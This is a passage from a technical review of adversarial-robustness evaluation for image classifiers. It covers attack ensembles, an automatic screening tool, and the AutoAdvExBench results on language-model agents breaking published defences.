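Newer robust models have closed part of the gap in clean accuracy with ordinary networks. On ImageNet, the average for robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, while the best ordinary network improved from 87.5% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary network.

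### Ensembles of minimum-distance attacks

AutoAttack tests a model at one budget, so plotting the whole curve of accuracy against budget requires a separate run for every point. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built an alternative from minimum-distance attacks, which need only one run.

They began with a pool of attacks, including a version of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and expands it after each failure. For every image, they recorded the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robustness the pool can give.

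Running every attack in full takes too long, so they selected a faster combination. Starting with no attacks, their program repeatedly added whichever attack, or extra steps for an attack, moved the combined curve furthest toward the frontier per additional query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. This produced versions that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend it later.

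Their score for an attack compares areas under curves. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 10. An attack that achieved nothing would leave an area of 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the frontier leaves an area of 4 and an attack leaves 4.2, that attack has removed 4.8 of the 5 units the pool could remove, so it scores 96%.

Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1 changes, 12 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity. The improvement is clearest for L2, where one ImageNet model's score rose from 93.7% to 98.4%. For L-infinity, the two methods always differed by less than one point, so these results give little reason to distrust existing RobustBench scores at 8/255.

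The comparison also has weaknesses. A score of 100% means only that an attack is as good as the whole pool, which may miss closer adversarial images. Scionis and colleagues estimated AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets joined by straight lines, which could make it look slightly weaker than it is. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most 7,566 at its standard L2 budget. Because most of the models came from RobustBench, the tests don't show how the ensembles would handle randomised or purifying defences.

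Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of defences depends on the budget. Under L-infinity changes, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places as the budget varied. They found only one pair whose curves cross above the standard budget, so most of these moves probably happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy affects the ranking more. They propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing a budget, but a reader can't use the area to check a claim about robustness at 8/255.

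### Automatic screening

AUTO-ART, a tool presented by the independent researcher Talluri, combines more than 50 attacks with quick checks that run before them. One check estimates robustness from how well a network's inner features separate the classes, which is reportedly about 30 times faster than running an attack. Another tests for masked gradients. Talluri reports that 92% of the cases flagged for gradient masking did have it, and that the tool's quick ranking of models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's ranking.

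A correlation of 0.81 means that the two rankings order about one pair of models in ten differently. That is good enough to decide which models to test first, but too rough to settle a close comparison. The 92% covers only the cases that the tool flagged, so it doesn't show how many masked networks the tool missed. Agreement with AutoAttack is also limited evidence, because a quick check could reproduce AutoAttack's mistakes. Talluri notes that the feature-based check has been validated only on convolutional networks, whereas several of the strongest ImageNet models are transformers.

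### Language models as attackers

AutoAttack and AUTO-ART choose from attacks that people have already written. Adapting an attack to a new defence means reading the defence's code, finding out why the gradient fails and writing a replacement. Tramèr and colleagues thought this work was impossible to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it.

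An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes how they collected the defences. They started with 612,495 preprints from ten years and used a simple text classifier to find about 10,000 that might concern adversarial images. They used GPT-4o to narrow these to 1,652 possible defences, then picked 211 papers by hand that had public code and differed enough from one another. Even after several hours of work on each, they could run the code for only 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 exercise-style defences from a Google self-study course, which reimplements published ideas as simply as possible.

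The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within a perturbation limit of 8/255, or 0.3 for MNIST. It can run programs and revise its attack any number of times. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

This threshold is easy to check automatically, but it doesn't quite match what a security researcher means by a broken defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 87.14% clean accuracy, so an attacker would have to reduce its accuracy to below 43.57%, but AutoAttack only reduces it to 44.04%. An agent could therefore match the best standard attack on a sound defence and still fail, so a perfect score may not be possible.

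The final results, which Carlini and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, show a large gap between the two sets.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as the other. A test that used only exercises would have missed most of the difference between them.

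The earlier version of the study shows where the agents got stuck. They worked in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, attacking it with FGSM and extending that attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences at that point, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations. It couldn't run the other 20 defences, so it never computed gradients for them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Agents that reached the last stage and encountered obfuscated gradients never correctly identified a remedy.

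Some of the defences already had published attacks, which could have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since success rates were low and giving a model the attack paper didn't significantly raise them. That reasoning may not hold for models that are better at using such papers.

These figures are from mid-2025, and agents may do better now. The best single model's success rate on real defences had already risen from 21% to 30% within a few months. Many of the early failures came from old libraries and untidy code, which better programming skills would help agents overcome. Attempts in the earlier tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so a designer could run an agent on every new defence before publishing it. The designer could easily verify a successful attack by classifying the altered images, but a failed attack would be weak evidence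 that the defence is robust, because the agent may never have got its code to run.
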